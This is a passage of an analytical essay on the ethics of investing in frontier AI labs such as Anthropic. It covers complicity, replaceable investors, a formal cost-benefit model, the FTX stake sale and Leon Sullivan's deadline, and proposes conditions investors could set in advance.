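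As for integrity, Glover thought that a person who keeps his hands clean at other people's expense cares too much about his own virtue. He retold a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel uses an onion to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover argued that we can admire people who refuse on principle and still think they chose wrongly.

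An investor accused of lacking integrity could reply that refusing to invest would have protected her integrity but harmed others. This reply works only if her refusal really would have harmed someone. If another billionaire worried about AI would have bought the shares, she could have refused without harming anyone.

### Wrong in itself, right on balance

Some philosophers reject Glover's starting point because they think people can share responsibility for a wrong without changing how it turns out. This is a form of complicity, which is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Christopher Kutz's example is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which about 8,000 airmen took part. No ordinary crew member made a difference to the result, so if only individual effects counted, hardly any of them would be accountable for the bombing.

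According to Luban's *Complicity and Lesser Evils* (2021), Kutz concludes that anyone who intentionally takes part in a collective wrong is accountable for it, whatever difference they made. Kutz's chapter on shareholders, *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability* (2010), begins "Participation means implication." On this view, if a lab is doing wrong, an investor shares the responsibility even if the funding round would have filled without her.

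She might reply that buying shares isn't taking part. Someone whose pension fund holds a little Anthropic stock has hardly joined a plan to build advanced AI. The reply is less convincing for a large early backer like Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round and had a say in who sat on its board. He looks more like a participant than a bystander with a financial interest.

An investor may contribute to the harm a lab does without joining in a group action. The philosopher Katz, writing about people who buy from companies that do wrong, finds it hard to see a purchase as joining a group action. But he argues that each purchase is still one of the causes of the harm, even when so many people buy that no single purchase matters. The same reasoning applies to buying new shares in a lab. If an investor's cheque paid for a training run, it was a cause of that run even if someone else was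 ready to pay instead. Luban writes that it would be "insane to deny causation", whether or not this excuse removes guilt.

None of this shows that the investor should have declined. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue that contributing to a wrong can be wrong in itself and yet the right thing to do, if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. They judge how blameworthy a contributor is by how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly she contributed, how much she contributed, and how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

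How bad the wrong is depends on what one thinks of frontier labs. Training these models is a grave wrong if it exposes everyone to a risk of death they haven't agreed to. But if Anthropic makes the world safer, there may be no wrong for an investor to be complicit in. Knowing the danger counts against the careful investor. Tallinn understood it better than almost anyone else who might have bought the shares, and nobody forced him to invest. A venture capitalist who had never considered the risk could plead ignorance. The careful investor may therefore be more blameworthy as well as a better shareholder.

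Being replaceable makes an investor's contribution smaller, but she still contributes. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their scheme, gives the example of someone who smuggles a rifle past security for an assassin. That help is essential because the murder couldn't realistically happen without it. Help is only potentially essential if the wrong would depend on it in some versions of events but not in others. A replaceable investor's money is potentially essential, because the lab would have depended on it only if other investors had held back.

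An investor who backs a lab for the proceeds shares more of its purpose than one who backs it for influence, even if she intends to give all the proceeds away. She needs the lab to succeed commercially, while an investor who wants influence can hope that it slows down and sells less.

The hardest condition for an investor to meet is that taking part is the only way to achieve the greater good. Tallinn never invested in OpenAI, yet he met its safety researchers regularly, so investing isn't the only way to be heard. He could also have hedged against fast progress by buying Alphabet shares, which wouldn't have given a young lab any money. His strongest answer is that AI safety needed money and no other investment open to him was likely to pay as well as a successful lab.

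Even if that answer succeeds, he isn't in the same position as someone who did nothing wrong. Luban borrows Williams's phrase "moral remainder" for what is left over when a justified act has something morally bad about it. An investor might, for example, owe the people she helped put at risk an honest account of what she hoped to achieve and whether it worked.

### Choosing the lesser evil

Hannah Arendt distrusted this kind of balancing. Her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* is about Germans who kept their posts under Hitler and later said they had stayed to prevent something worse. She was writing about crimes incomparably worse than anything an AI company has done, and she said most of her argument applied to totalitarian states. But she also observed more generally that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil." She described how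 officials accepted one anti-Jewish measure after another because they thought refusing to cooperate would make matters worse, until nothing worse was possible.

Investors could lose track of their limits in a similar way over much smaller matters. Anthropic sought Gulf money when its rivals were already dealing with Gulf governments, and dropped its promise to pause when its rivals were pressing ahead. A backer who accepted both decisions because a less careful lab might otherwise win may find it hard to say what she would refuse. Each decision could still have been right on its merits. She would find that easier to judge if she had written down her limits before investing, as one Anthropic employee did before joining.

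Luban tests Arendt's warning against the cases of two lawyers who served the Third Reich. Helmuth James von Moltke used his post to press the army to obey international law, and died for his part in the resistance. Bernhard Lösener helped draft the Nuremberg Laws, which took away Jews' rights as citizens, and fought for clauses that made the laws apply to fewer people. Neither man's judgement decayed as Arendt predicted, and Luban concludes that her position is too simple. But he thinks only continual effort to do some good, or to prevent some definite harm, can justify staying.

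Some investors would fail that test. On the weaker version of the displacement argument, a careful shareholder improves matters just by not pushing for speed. Luban gives no credit to people who keep their positions and become complacent. He also describes the "effectiveness" trap, a term from James Thomson, an American official who resigned over the Vietnam War. People keep quiet today so that others will listen to them on something more important later, and they end up never speaking up. A director or a friend of the founders could easily do the same.

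Lösener claimed that a Nazi zealot would have replaced him. Luban asks why Lösener was so sure, since the superior who would have chosen his successor was partly on his side. The cases are vastly different morally, but the same question arises about Anthropic's first round, since the founders might well have chosen another sympathetic investor if Tallinn had declined.

Arendt admired the people who had withdrawn from public life. For an investor, following their example is most useful before she buys shares, because once the lab has her money, selling only passes the shares to someone else. Selling may still free her to speak more openly.

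### Tallinn, Wei Dai and the choice of a policy

Arendt also argued that even a dictatorship would struggle if enough people withdrew their support, because no leader can accomplish anything without help, so refusal can do more than protect one person's conscience. Similarly, a lab that can easily replace one investor may not be able to replace all its sympathetic investors at once.

Tallinn had something similar in mind when he conceded that the criticism of his investing was fair from the perspective of functional decision theory. According to this theory, a person should choose as if her decision also determined what everyone who reasons the same way will do. If ten people reason the same way, each should ask what would happen if all ten made the same choice.

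Tallinn cited Wei Dai's refusal to invest as an example. Dai replied that he hadn't used this theory. He finds it too unclear to apply in practice and relies mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. Tallinn explained that he used the term loosely, for thinking about policies that people in similar positions might follow, and that he considered his position similar to Dai's. Dai suspected that the theory, properly worked out, would link a typical person's choice only to those of near-exact copies of that person. Another participant argued that it could link a person's choice only to those of others who follow the theory. If that is right, Tallinn can't use it to influence venture capitalists' choices.

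Dai's own worries about signalling approval, adding to the danger and becoming biased don't depend on any of this. He thought one reason the company had invited people worried about AI to invest was to gain their implicit approval.

As Dai remembers the offer, small investors like him would have bought their shares through a pooled fund whose manager held all the votes and wasn't known for worrying about AI. If he is right, he couldn't have influenced the company by investing. He would have endorsed it in return for only a claim on its profits.

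One critic told Dai that his stake would have been too small to matter, and that he could have invested and said publicly that he wasn't endorsing the company. Another participant doubted that this would have worked. Investors who criticise a company may be shut out of later funding rounds, and this participant thought most of Anthropic's early staff joined because people concerned about safety seemed to approve of it. In 2023 Tallinn called the founding of Anthropic "proliferation" without any known penalty, but a lead investor can speak more frankly than a small one.

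Dai says he doesn't regret his decision, even when reminded that he could have had about 350 times the money to give away. He finds it hard to identify people or projects he is confident won't do more harm than good. This is a serious challenge to the proceeds route, because a larger fortune gives a donor little reason to take part in something she thinks is dangerous if she doubts that her grants help.

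### Ten investors who count on each other

A group of cautious investors can fund a lab that they would all prefer to delay. Suppose the lab needs $100 million to start, and ten such investors are each willing to put in up to $20 million, so any five of them could fund it. The founders offer each a $10 million stake. Each investor correctly reasons that the others would cover her share if she declined, so all ten invest and the lab starts on time.

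We can score the outcomes by how much good they do. If careless outsiders own the whole lab and it starts on time, the score is 0. If cautious people own it, the score is 20. A year's delay scores 100, even if outsiders end up owning everything. Each cautious investor also thinks she would spend the profits slightly better than the other nine would, which she counts as 1 point. If she alone declines, the others take her shares and, by her reckoning, the score falls from 20 to 19, so she invests. But if all ten had declined, and the lab had needed a year to find other money, the score would have been 100.

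Each investor goes wrong partly because she has two different replacements in mind. She believes the round will fill without her because other cautious investors would take her place, but she believes her replacement would be worse because she is picturing an outsider. Her shares would actually go to someone much like herself. Each of the ten can truthfully say that her money would have come from somewhere else, although together they supplied every dollar.

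Outside money changes the result. Let *r* be the probability that outsiders would fill the round at once if all ten declined. Joint refusal is then worth

(1 − *r*) × 100,

which is more than the 20 points from investing together as long as *r* is below 80 percent. If *r* is 50 percent, refusing together scores 50. If it is 90 percent, refusing scores only 10, and the ten should invest.

The ten could agree to refuse. Any five of them can fund the lab, so an agreement needs at least six members. If exactly six agree, the round can go ahead once one of them breaks her word, but if all ten agree, it can't go ahead unless five do.

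Without an agreement, everything depends on how closely the investor thinks her choice is tied to the others'. Let *s* be the probability that the other nine will decline if she does, and suppose that otherwise they all invest. By her reckoning, declining is better when

*s* × [(1 − *r*) × 100 − 19] > 1.

If *r* is 50 percent, *s* only has to be above about 3 percent, because she gives up so little by declining. Someone who considers only what her own act causes would set *s* at zero if the others will never learn of her decision, however alike the ten investors are. Tallinn and Dai's disagreement about which people a decision is linked to can therefore change the answer, even if they agree on everything else.

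The opposite mistake is to act as though everyone will refuse when they won't. Glover gave the example of a country that disarms because the world would be better if every country did, and is then destroyed by one that kept its weapons. An investor who declines alone runs a much smaller risk. But if the other nine go ahead, her refusal hasn't delayed the lab, even though it would have been best for all ten to refuse.

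### When is joint refusal a real option?

Joint refusal can work when a few people control most of the money a lab could raise and know each other well enough to make an agreement and keep it. Anthropic's first round came fairly close to meeting these conditions, since Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research could easily have discussed the matter. It is harder to say whether outsiders would have replaced them quickly, because Tallinn and Midha give such different accounts of the market in 2021.

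The value of a delay also depends on what Anthropic's founders would have done without funding. They had already left OpenAI, and might have joined another lab or gone back. If they had sped up a less careful company, the year's delay in the example would have been worth much less than 100 points, and might even have done harm. The investors would have needed to judge what the founders would do next, as well as who else would fund them.

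By the Series F in 2025, a joint refusal by the cautious investors would have had almost no effect on funding, because *r* in the example was close to 1. They would have given up the benefits of owning shares, which were small by then, without delaying anything.

Careful backers also give a lab their approval, however, and a venture fund that replaced Tallinn's money couldn't replace the approval of someone known for fearing AI. A lab with plenty of capital might still lose recruits if all such people refused to back it. Their disapproval seems to have had little effect on investors by the time Anthropic listed. The Center for AI Safety called the company unsafe the day before trading began, and the shares still opened about a third above the offering price. A joint public refusal would probably have hurt Anthropic more in 2021, when it had no product and was still trying to persuade its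 first few dozen employees to join.

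## Under what conditions would the argument justify a stake?

An investor who can't persuade the others to refuse with her still has to decide what to do alone. If she judges the choice by its consequences, she should buy the stake when

(*o* × *v* × *w* × *H*) + *P* > (*n* × *D*) + *E* + *J*.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *o* | Chance that the lab faces a dangerous decision while she owns the shares |
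| *v* | How much likelier she is than the replacement investor to object to it |
| *w* | Chance that an objection works |
| *H* | Harm avoided if it works |
| *P* | Good her profits do, minus the good the same money would have done if she had given it away at once |
| *n* | Share of her money that the lab would otherwise have lacked |
| *D* | Harm if the lab would otherwise have lacked all of it |
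| *E* | Cost of endorsing the lab |
| *J* | Cost of the bias that comes with owning the shares |

This expands the formula in the first section by splitting *c*, the cost of taking part, into *E* and *J*, and by using *n* to allow for a round that would have filled only partly without her. If she is 90 percent sure that the lab would have replaced all her money, and thinks it would otherwise have replaced none, the expected value of *n* is 10 percent. It is also 10 percent if the lab would certainly have replaced 90 percent of her money.

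### A $124 million round

Suppose one investor buys a whole $124 million round, the size of Anthropic's Series A. All other numbers in this example are invented.

She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the lab will face a dangerous decision while she owns the shares. She is 60 percentage points likelier than the replacement to object, and an objection has a 5 percent chance of working. Her influence is then worth

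0.5 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.015,

or 1.5 percent of the harm avoided. If 5 percent of her money is new to the lab, it gets $6.2 million that it would otherwise have lacked. If 30 percent is new, it gets $37.2 million. For an investor who cares only about influence, and ignoring endorsement and bias, *H* has to be more than 3.3 times *D* in the first case and more than 20 times *D* in the second.

To include the profits, we can measure everything in dollars of AI safety spending in 2021. Suppose that avoiding the harm is worth $1 billion of such spending, and that each new dollar for the lab cancels the good done by one safety dollar. She expects a tenfold return, a 50 percent chance that the money arrives in time, and each later dollar to do a quarter as much good as a 2021 dollar. Her profits are then worth $1.24 billion × 0.5 ÷ 4, or $155 million. Giving away the $124 million at once would have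 been worth $124 million, so the difference, *P*, is $31 million.

| Value in millions of dollars | 5% of the money is new | 30% of the money is new |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | +15 | +15 |
| Profits | +31 | +31 |
| Harm from new money | −6.2 | −37.2 |
| Left to cover endorsement and bias | 39.8 | 8.8 |

The profits contribute about twice as much as the influence. But $31 million is a small difference between two large sums, so a small change in the assumptions can change it a lot. If the chance that the money arrives in time falls from 50 to 40 percent, *P* drops to zero. In the 30 percent case, the stake then does more harm than good even before she counts endorsement and bias.

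The investor's influence would matter more than the profits if avoiding the harm were worth more than about $2.1 billion. The badness of extinction isn't enough to show that it is, because it makes safety spending more valuable too. She would have to expect the lab to face a decision that matters a great deal compared with what money can buy. She could also try to raise *w*, the chance of success. Raising it from 5 to 50 percent would multiply the value of her influence by ten, whereas even certainty that a dangerous decision was coming would only double it.

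The harm from her endorsement could easily exceed the $8.8 million left in the 30 percent case. If five researchers joined the lab because they trust her judgement, and each would have done $2 million of good elsewhere, the loss would be $10 million. Hoffman made a similar objection to Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

Bias affects the calculation in two ways. It distorts the estimates she uses, which is a reason to get them from people with no stake. It may also make her a more forgiving shareholder. If the gap between her willingness to object and the replacement's shrinks from 60 points to 30, her influence loses half its value, or $7.5 million.

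### FTX's $500 million

Bankman-Fried invested $500 million in Anthropic when it was worth $3.4 billion, according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026) puts the stake at 44.5 million shares, about 13.56 percent of the company. That works out to $11.23 a share, the price Notice gives for the Series B.

The shares carried no vote on general matters, so they offered him only their proceeds and whatever influence he could have by talking to the people who ran Anthropic. In the example, losing the vote might cut the chance that an objection works from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the value of influence from $15 million to $3 million. The advantage over a replacement would probably shrink too, because a careless owner of the same shares couldn't vote for anything dangerous.

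If 5 percent of the $500 million was new to Anthropic, the lab gained $25 million. At 30 percent, it gained $150 million, more than the whole Series A. The higher figure seems closer to the truth, because Bankman-Fried's $500 million made up about 86 percent of the round he invested in and Anthropic had no public product. On the example's other assumptions, the expected profits were worth $125 million, so the stake is easily justified at 5 percent but not justified at 30 percent.

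He ended up with no profits to spend. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and Bankman-Fried received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. The shares passed to FTX's bankruptcy estate, which had to recover money for customers and other creditors. The estate told the court it wanted flexibility over when and how to sell so it could "monetize" the holding, according to Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*.

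The FTX estate sold the Anthropic shares in two batches in 2024. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* gives the three largest sums for the first batch, and Sigalos's *FTX estate selling majority stake in AI startup Anthropic for $884 million* (2024) names other buyers. Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in 450 million sale* reports the second batch, and BeInCrypto counts more than 20 funds besides G Squared.

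| Buyer | Date of sale agreement | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| ATIC Third International, linked to Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala | March 2024 | Nearly $500 million |
| Jane Street, a trading firm where Bankman-Fried once worked | March 2024 | Nearly $100 million |
| Funds run by Fidelity | March 2024 | Over $44 million |
| Others, including HOF Capital and the Ford Foundation | March 2024 | Roughly $240 million |
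| G Squared, a venture capital fund | May 2024 | About $135 million |
| More than 20 other funds | May 2024 | Roughly $317 million |

The estate received about $1.3 billion, roughly $800 million more than FTX had paid, according to EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026). The money went towards repaying creditors. The later gains went to the buyers. *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) put those gains at about $35 billion in the week of the listing.

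Few investors will lose their shares through fraud, but they could also lose them through bankruptcy or divorce before the shares have paid for anything. An investor who expects to hold for ten years should reduce both *P* and *o* to allow for this risk. Whoever gets the shares next is unlikely to choose a buyer on AI safety grounds, and a bankruptcy estate may not be free to do so.

### Selling to someone worse

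An investor who bought a stake to keep it from a less careful owner seems to need a justification for later selling it to one. This makes it awkward to justify the stake by its proceeds, since she has to sell to get them. Taken strictly, the displacement argument implies that she should hold the shares forever or sell only to people as careful as herself, who might pay less.

The risk of later selling to a less scrupulous buyer is smallest when the shares carry little influence. After FTX collapsed, someone in the online discussion *If FTX is liquidated who ends up controlling Anthropic* asked whether the next owner of its stake would get a board seat. The stake had no votes, which made it nearly useless to Bankman-Fried as a source of influence but also fairly safe to sell to Abu Dhabi. A board seat would have been more useful to a careful investor, but also more dangerous to hand over.

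Non-voting shares held by Anthropic's business partners generally gain votes when an unaffiliated investor buys them.

A seller can't rely on the lab to keep careless buyers out. Anthropic's founders had the right to challenge buyers of FTX's stake, according to PYMNTS. But the company ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds, which don't cover how an investor would behave if a model looked dangerous. Its standards can also change, as they did when it later accepted money from Qatar.

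Selling has one moral advantage over the original purchase, because it gives the lab no money. A company raises cash when it issues new shares, but when an existing shareholder sells, the buyer pays that shareholder. Anthropic's public offering included both kinds of sale. Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 956,351,354 shares at $83 each and that existing holders were selling 23,648,646. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the total as $81.3 billion. About $79.4 billion of that went to Anthropic, before fees, and about $2 billion went to the holders. The banks later bought more new shares under an option, which brought the total to $93.5 billion.

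A lab may still benefit slightly from resales, because employees value their shares more if they can sell them, and a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money later. But these effects are far smaller than those of investing directly in the lab, so an investor deciding whether to sell can mostly ignore *n* × *D*. She should sell if spending the cash now would do more good than keeping her influence and spending the profits, which may be larger, later.

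That decision gets easier once the shares trade publicly. The FTX estate dealt with particular buyers and sold one of them more than a third of its Anthropic stake. Someone who sells on an exchange doesn't choose the buyer. A careless fund that wants a million shares can get them from thousands of other people, so "If I don't sell them, someone else will" is almost exactly true. The buyer of a small block also gets very little power over the lab.

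The same facts undermine the argument for buying listed shares. Someone who buys Anthropic stock from another investor on Nasdaq gives the lab nothing, so *n* is zero, but she also gains almost no influence. It therefore hardly matters whether the next buyer is less scrupulous, and her choice depends almost entirely on whether the profits would do more good than giving the money away now.

Anthropic's early backers may soon have to decide whether to sell. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. Anthropic proposed letting holders of other restricted shares start selling in four stages, at 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). If the final terms kept that timetable,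 the first stage opens on 15 December 2026 and the last on 2 February 2027. Tallinn and the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz's stake would then have to weigh their influence against the good they could do with cash.

### Leon Sullivan's deadline

Investors who stay to influence a company can always find a reason to stay another year. Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, dealt with this by setting a deadline. He joined the board of General Motors in 1971, and at his first shareholder meeting he broke with the rest of the board by opposing the company's business in South Africa under apartheid, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Sullivan Principles*. By 1975 he had not persuaded any company to leave South Africa, The Harvard Crimson reported.

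In 1977 Sullivan tried to make companies behave better while they stayed in South Africa. The Sullivan Principles asked them to desegregate their workplaces, pay people equally for equal work and promote more Black employees. Twelve companies signed at first, and 125 had signed by 1987. In 1984 Sullivan made the principles more demanding by adding recognition of Black unions and work against apartheid laws.

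Sullivan eventually gave the South African government until 31 May 1987 to end apartheid. Three days after the deadline, he called on nearly 200 American companies to leave the country within nine months, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa*. He still thought his principles had been a "catalyst for change" and that many companies had made great strides. But Black South Africans still couldn't vote, and he had said in advance what he would do if apartheid survived.

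The deadline bound only Sullivan. A council of 104 chief executives whose firms had signed the principles regretted his call and opposed wholesale withdrawal. Mobil's chief executive said they would have to carry out "the Sullivan Principles without Sullivan". Sullivan had let the companies use his name for ten years, and he couldn't undo the benefit they had gained from it. Multinational Monitor had already reported in 1985 that companies were using the principles as an excuse not to leave. Levy's *Black Power in the Boardroom* (2019) rejects both the charge that Sullivan was a "sellout" and the companies' publicity about what the principles had achieved.

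Sullivan also worried about who would replace the American companies when they left. He feared for Black workers and hoped the companies would sell to buyers who promoted equal opportunity. He thought an embargo would work only if other countries stayed out too, so he wanted Congress to consider restraints on any nation that moved in. One director couldn't have solved that problem by timing his departure well. Tallinn's call for governments to stop AI training follows a similar logic.

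An AI investor would find it harder to set such a clear test. Everyone could see whether apartheid was still law, whereas people disagree about whether a lab has become reckless. If she promised to leave "if the lab stops caring about safety", she could justify staying in almost any situation.

### Conditions to set before investing

A careful investor could state four things before investing. The table gives examples of conditions that a backer of Anthropic might have written in 2021.

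| Condition | Example | Does the lab have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Named rights | "I choose one director, and the board hears about a major release 30 days beforehand" | Yes |
| Published concerns | "This company may make other labs move faster" | No |
| A dated condition for leaving | "If there is no written policy on when to pause by the end of 2023, or if the company later drops it, I will buy no more shares and sell when I can" | No, unless it can block the sale |
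| A commitment to speak | "I will announce within a week whether the company has met my conditions" | Only if she needs an exception to a confidentiality agreement |

An investor can check whether she has any influence to count by listing the rights her stake gives her. If none of them bears on a dangerous decision, she should treat *w* as her chance of winning by private persuasion, and the proceeds will probably have to justify the stake.

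If the investor published her concerns before investing, as Ellen suggested to Tallinn, she would lower *E*, because an engineer who sees her name would also see her doubts. This would also help with bias. Ellen warned that investing in a lab can make it socially harder to criticise it later, and the investor would find it easier to repeat a published criticism than to make a new one.

The dated condition in the table would have produced a clear result. In September 2023, a few months before the deadline, Anthropic published a policy that included a promise to pause. It replaced that promise in February 2026. A backer who had committed to the condition would then have had to start looking for a buyer, nine months before the listing made it easy to sell.

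She might have thought that was a mistake. Karnofsky, who shared many of her worries, defended the change, and nobody in 2021 could have foreseen all the reasons for it. A rigid rule could force her to sell because of a decision she has come to support. She could instead promise either to leave or to explain publicly why she is staying. This promise is weaker than Sullivan's deadline, but it would stop her from letting the condition lapse silently.

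Leaving also puts little pressure on a lab that already has her money. Paying in instalments would be more effective. An investor who splits $124 million into four equal payments still has $93 million after the first, which she could withhold if the lab broke its promises, much as Microsoft could have withheld support from OpenAI in 2023. Instalments would also limit the new money she supplies if she is wrong about the lab.

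The commitment to speak matters most when an investor has no other power. Tallinn and Moskovitz have both criticised the AI race in public, but neither is known to have said in 2021 what would make him speak out. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether they spoke as soon as Anthropic broke a condition they had set or only after putting it off for years. Open Philanthropy came closer to setting out its conditions with its OpenAI grant. It published the questions it would ask in its reviews, but didn't say which answers would make it leave.

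### Would a lab accept these terms?

One objection is that conditions meant to make careful investors more effective could keep them out. Founders may turn down an investor who arrives with a list of public doubts and a date for leaving. Someone quieter would then buy the shares, and he may be the careless investor she hoped to displace.

Three of the four conditions don't normally need the lab's consent, although founders could still refuse an investor's money because of them. She loses little if she wanted influence, because a lab that won't tolerate published doubts probably wouldn't have listened to private ones. But she may lose a great deal if she wanted the proceeds. In the example with 5 percent new money, most of the benefit came from profits, which a quiet investor would have earned just as well. An investor who wants the proceeds therefore has a reason to drop the demand for named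 rights, though she should hesitate to hide her doubts, since that would increase the harm done by her endorsement.

Bargaining for influence has a deeper difficulty. A lab has most reason to accept her terms when it can't easily get the money elsewhere, but in that case much of her money is new to the lab and *n* × *D* is large. When plenty of other investors are willing to fund the lab, her money does little harm, but the lab has no need to give her anything for it. The argument therefore works best when the lab could easily replace her money but would struggle to find another shareholder like her.

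The founders might accept conditions from an investor like that because they want her name, advice or contacts. Anthropic may have been in this position in 2021, if Tallinn is right that it could have raised the money from venture firms but preferred backers who shared its aims. It did accept the director he wanted. But if his bargaining power came from his reputation, his endorsement was valuable to the company, and *E* can't have been small. He would have needed to get enough in return to outweigh it, and the best time to ask for that was before he sent the money.
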